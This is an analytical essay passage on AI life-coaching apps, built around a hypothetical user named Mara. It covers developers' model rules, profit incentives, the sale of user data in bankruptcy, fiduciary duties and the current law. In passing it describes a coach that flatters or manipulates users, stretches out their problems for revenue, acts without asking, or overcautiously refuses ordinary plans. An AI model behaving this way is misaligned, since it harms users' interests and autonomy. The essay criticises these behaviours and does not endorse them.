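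Another is a "guardian angel" that monitors for signs that the user is about to do something she could seriously regret. Branwen's version is instead a copy of the user. If Mara is writing an angry email to her managing partner at 11 p.m., the monitor could stay silent, show a small mark she can click, ask her a question or give an explicit warning, depending on how serious the mistake would be. It could also offer to hold the email until morning. If she had switched on the option, it could alert someone she trusts.

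Graded responses are better than simply obeying or blocking Mara, but they depend on good predictions. Suppose she sends 1,000 emails a month and would regret five of them. A detector that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the others would give her four useful warnings and about 20 false alarms. She would probably turn it off within a week. Forethought expects that such tools will need to be very reliable before people tolerate them, and that the people who would gain most from reflection may be the least willing to start.

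Forethought also recognises that people may find a guardian angel paternalistic, and suggests presenting it as a way of "catching silly mistakes" rather than "enhancing human judgement". "Catching silly mistakes" is a fair description if the tool only flags a missing attachment or an unfortunate tone. But in Forethought's sketch, it also checks for actions that conflict with the user's stated values, and the description would hide the function Mara most needs to know about before she agrees.

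### What developers tell their models

Many coaching apps run on a general model from a large developer, so that developer's rules apply beneath any the app company adds. Anthropic's rules are in *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training. Under these rules, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and also give weight to their long-term flourishing. It can voice a concern about what a user wants, but should normally then help in the way she has chosen. It should not flatter her or encourage her to rely on it if that isn't in her interest.

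Claude may let people depend on it in ways they would approve of if they thought about it. For example, a user who needs some code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it, but it should act differently if she has said she wants to improve. This rule works well for Mara's tax return and her meetings because she has told the coach which skill matters to her. When a user hasn't said, Claude has to guess what she would want if she thought about it.

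To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude can draw on what people generally believe about how to be good for someone. Askell and colleagues note that we tend to see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. These beliefs are a good guide to how a coach should talk to Mara, but they don't settle whether she should borrow a large sum to become a partner.

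OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) likewise aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and rules out using the company's models to manipulate people. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then OpenAI's instructions for particular products, then those of the company that builds an app on the model, and then the user's. Guidelines come last, and a model can set them aside if the context calls for it. OpenAI prefers to put as many of its rules as possible at this level to avoid paternalism.

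OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several revisions that affect coaching. Since September 2025, a model that acts for a user should stay within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. A coach that cancelled Mara's dinner without asking would probably break this rule. The October 2025 revision added a rule, which app companies can't override, against language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. An August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

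The two companies want similar treatment for users but try to achieve it differently. Anthropic relies mostly on the model's judgement, which can adapt to unusual cases but is harder to predict. OpenAI's ranking is easier to check, but it puts the app company above Mara. OpenAI gives app companies broad freedom because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose customers. That may work for restrictions users notice and dislike, but it works less well for flattery, which many users prefer, or when Mara's employer has chosen the app. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect an app company's reasonable product decisions. Both developers acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so outsiders also need to test the models.

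### Who pays for the coach

A well-behaved model can still be part of a product that makes money from its users' weaknesses. Sax (2021), in *Optimization of What?*, argues that popular for-profit health apps promise to improve health but are designed above all to increase engagement and, through it, "conversion", which means making users profitable. Whether an app earns money from advertising, extra features, subscriptions or data, it can earn more if it has more active users.

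Sax's example is Headspace, a meditation app with a calm, simple design. In 2018 the company advertised for an analyst to find ways of increasing growth, retention and revenue, partly through experiments. Sax relied on job advertisements because companies keep such practices secret. The advertisements show what Headspace was trying to increase, but not that its users were worse off, since people also keep using an app because it helps them.

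Sax defines manipulation as deliberately interfering in someone's decision-making so that she serves the manipulator's ends, usually by targeting a weakness and hiding the attempt. A company needs much the same information to manipulate people as to help them. If the coach has data showing that Mara makes poor decisions when she is tired, it can hold back the angry email she writes at 11 p.m. or offer her an expensive annual plan at that hour.

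The danger takes different forms depending on who is paying:

| Who pays | Where their interests match Mara's | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | They need a coach that people want to use | The coach earns more if she stays in the app and buys what it mentions |
| Her employer | Both benefit if she is healthy and works well | The coach may treat exhaustion as her problem and never question her hours |
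| An insurer | Both benefit if she avoids illness | It may want her data to set prices, and gains little from benefits that arrive after she has changed insurer |
| Mara, by subscription | She can cancel if the coach doesn't help | The company loses income when she no longer needs it |

A subscription probably gives Mara the most control, but it doesn't remove the conflict. At $20 a month, a coach that solves her sleep problem in three months brings in $60, and one that keeps her slightly worried for two years brings in $480. Referrals from satisfied customers may make up the difference, but Mara can't easily tell whether another coach would have helped her sooner. A single fee for a three-month programme would remove the reason to prolong her problem, but the company would gain by doing as little as possible after she paid. Paying by results would bring back the problem of proxies, because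 somebody would have to choose which number counts as a result.

Mara won't tell a coach provided by her firm that she is thinking of leaving if she suspects that a partner will read what she says. The firm's contract with the coaching company should say that the firm sees nothing about individuals, and Mara should be able to read that contract before she starts.

### When the company is sold

A coach's records can reveal more than a medical file, since they may include Mara's doubts about her career and her quarrels with her sister. Those records may also end up with a company other than the one she trusted with them. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI, a service for talking to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot's *42 state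 attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the opposition to selling users' conversations.

In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that user data will move with the platform, except the accounts and data of users under 18. The sale still needs court approval.

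American bankruptcy law offers some protection for personal data. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on this data, a court must approve any sale that would break that promise, and must first appoint an independent ombudsman to examine the effect on privacy. But this safeguard doesn't apply if the policy allows the company to transfer data when it sells the business, as many policies do.

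The most reliable protection is for the company to hold little data worth selling. Mara's coach could store its notes on her own device, as Forethought suggests, and delete old conversations by default, though this would make it harder to learn whether the coaching worked. The follow-up questions in *Position* would create another record of what she regrets, so *Position* recommends making them voluntary and collecting as little as possible. The company could also keep her answers for research without keeping the conversations they refer to.

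### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers also learn people's secrets, but they are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act for the benefit of their patients and clients. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposes similar but more limited duties for online companies that collect sensitive information from people who have to trust them. These companies would have to protect the information and not use it against the people it came from. Under such a duty, Mara's coaching company couldn't time its sales offers for when she is exhausted. If the duty applied to whoever held the data, it would also bind anyone who bought the company.

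In the United States, registered companies that give automated investment advice already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, just as human investment advisers do. The duty falls on the company, so it doesn't depend on whether software can be loyal.

Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that company directors already owe loyalty to their shareholders and can't also serve users whose interests conflict with those of shareholders. Balkin answers that directors must obey the law while they pursue profits, so a legal duty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders. This seems right, since laws on pollution and safety limit directors in the same way.

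Khan and Pozen also doubt the comparison with doctors. A doctor can earn a living without working against patients, whereas a company that relies on targeted advertising profits from practices that harm its users. A mild duty might leave that business unchanged while making it look more trustworthy. The objection is strong against a coach funded by advertising, but much weaker against one that Mara pays for herself. A strict duty might force the advertising-funded coach to find another source of income, which supporters of the duty could count as a success.

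Loyalty to Mara is also harder to define than loyalty to an investor, who mostly wants a good return at an acceptable risk. If the law required coaching companies to promote users' best interests, the companies would have to decide what those interests are, and fear of lawsuits might make them overcautious. Mara's coach might refuse to help her plan any late night, for example. A narrower duty would avoid this by leaving Mara to judge what is good for her and only forbidding the company to put its own interests, or those of whoever pays it, ahead of hers. But this duty wouldn't stop a well-meaning company from accidentally training a coach that flatters its users.

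### What the law already covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some harmful manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a choice they otherwise wouldn't have made and that causes them, or is likely to cause them, significant harm. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend this effect, and the Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

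The ban would probably apply to a coach that deceived Mara into giving up her medication. It would less clearly cover one that sold her an overpriced annual plan when she was tired, because the loss may not be significant enough. The Act's separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities doesn't cover tiredness, because it applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

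In the United States, whether an AI coach counts as a medical device depends largely on what the company says it is for. Federal law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. Mara's coach can therefore offer to improve her sleep without review by the Food and Drug Administration, but an app that claims to treat insomnia may need it. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and health insurers, and usually stops applying to Mara's records once she has moved them to a consumer app.

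The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that mislead their customers. In 2023, it ordered the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Such enforcement depends heavily on what a company has promised, so one that discloses its data sharing in its terms is harder to punish.

California and New York also have companion chatbot laws that may cover a life coach if it builds a continuing personal relationship with its users. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, while California requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and adds protections for minors. These laws respond to the worst known cases and do much less for an adult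 who gets bad career advice. Mara's coach could praise every 70-hour week and still meet their main requirements, as long as it reminds her that it is a machine and has a procedure for crises.
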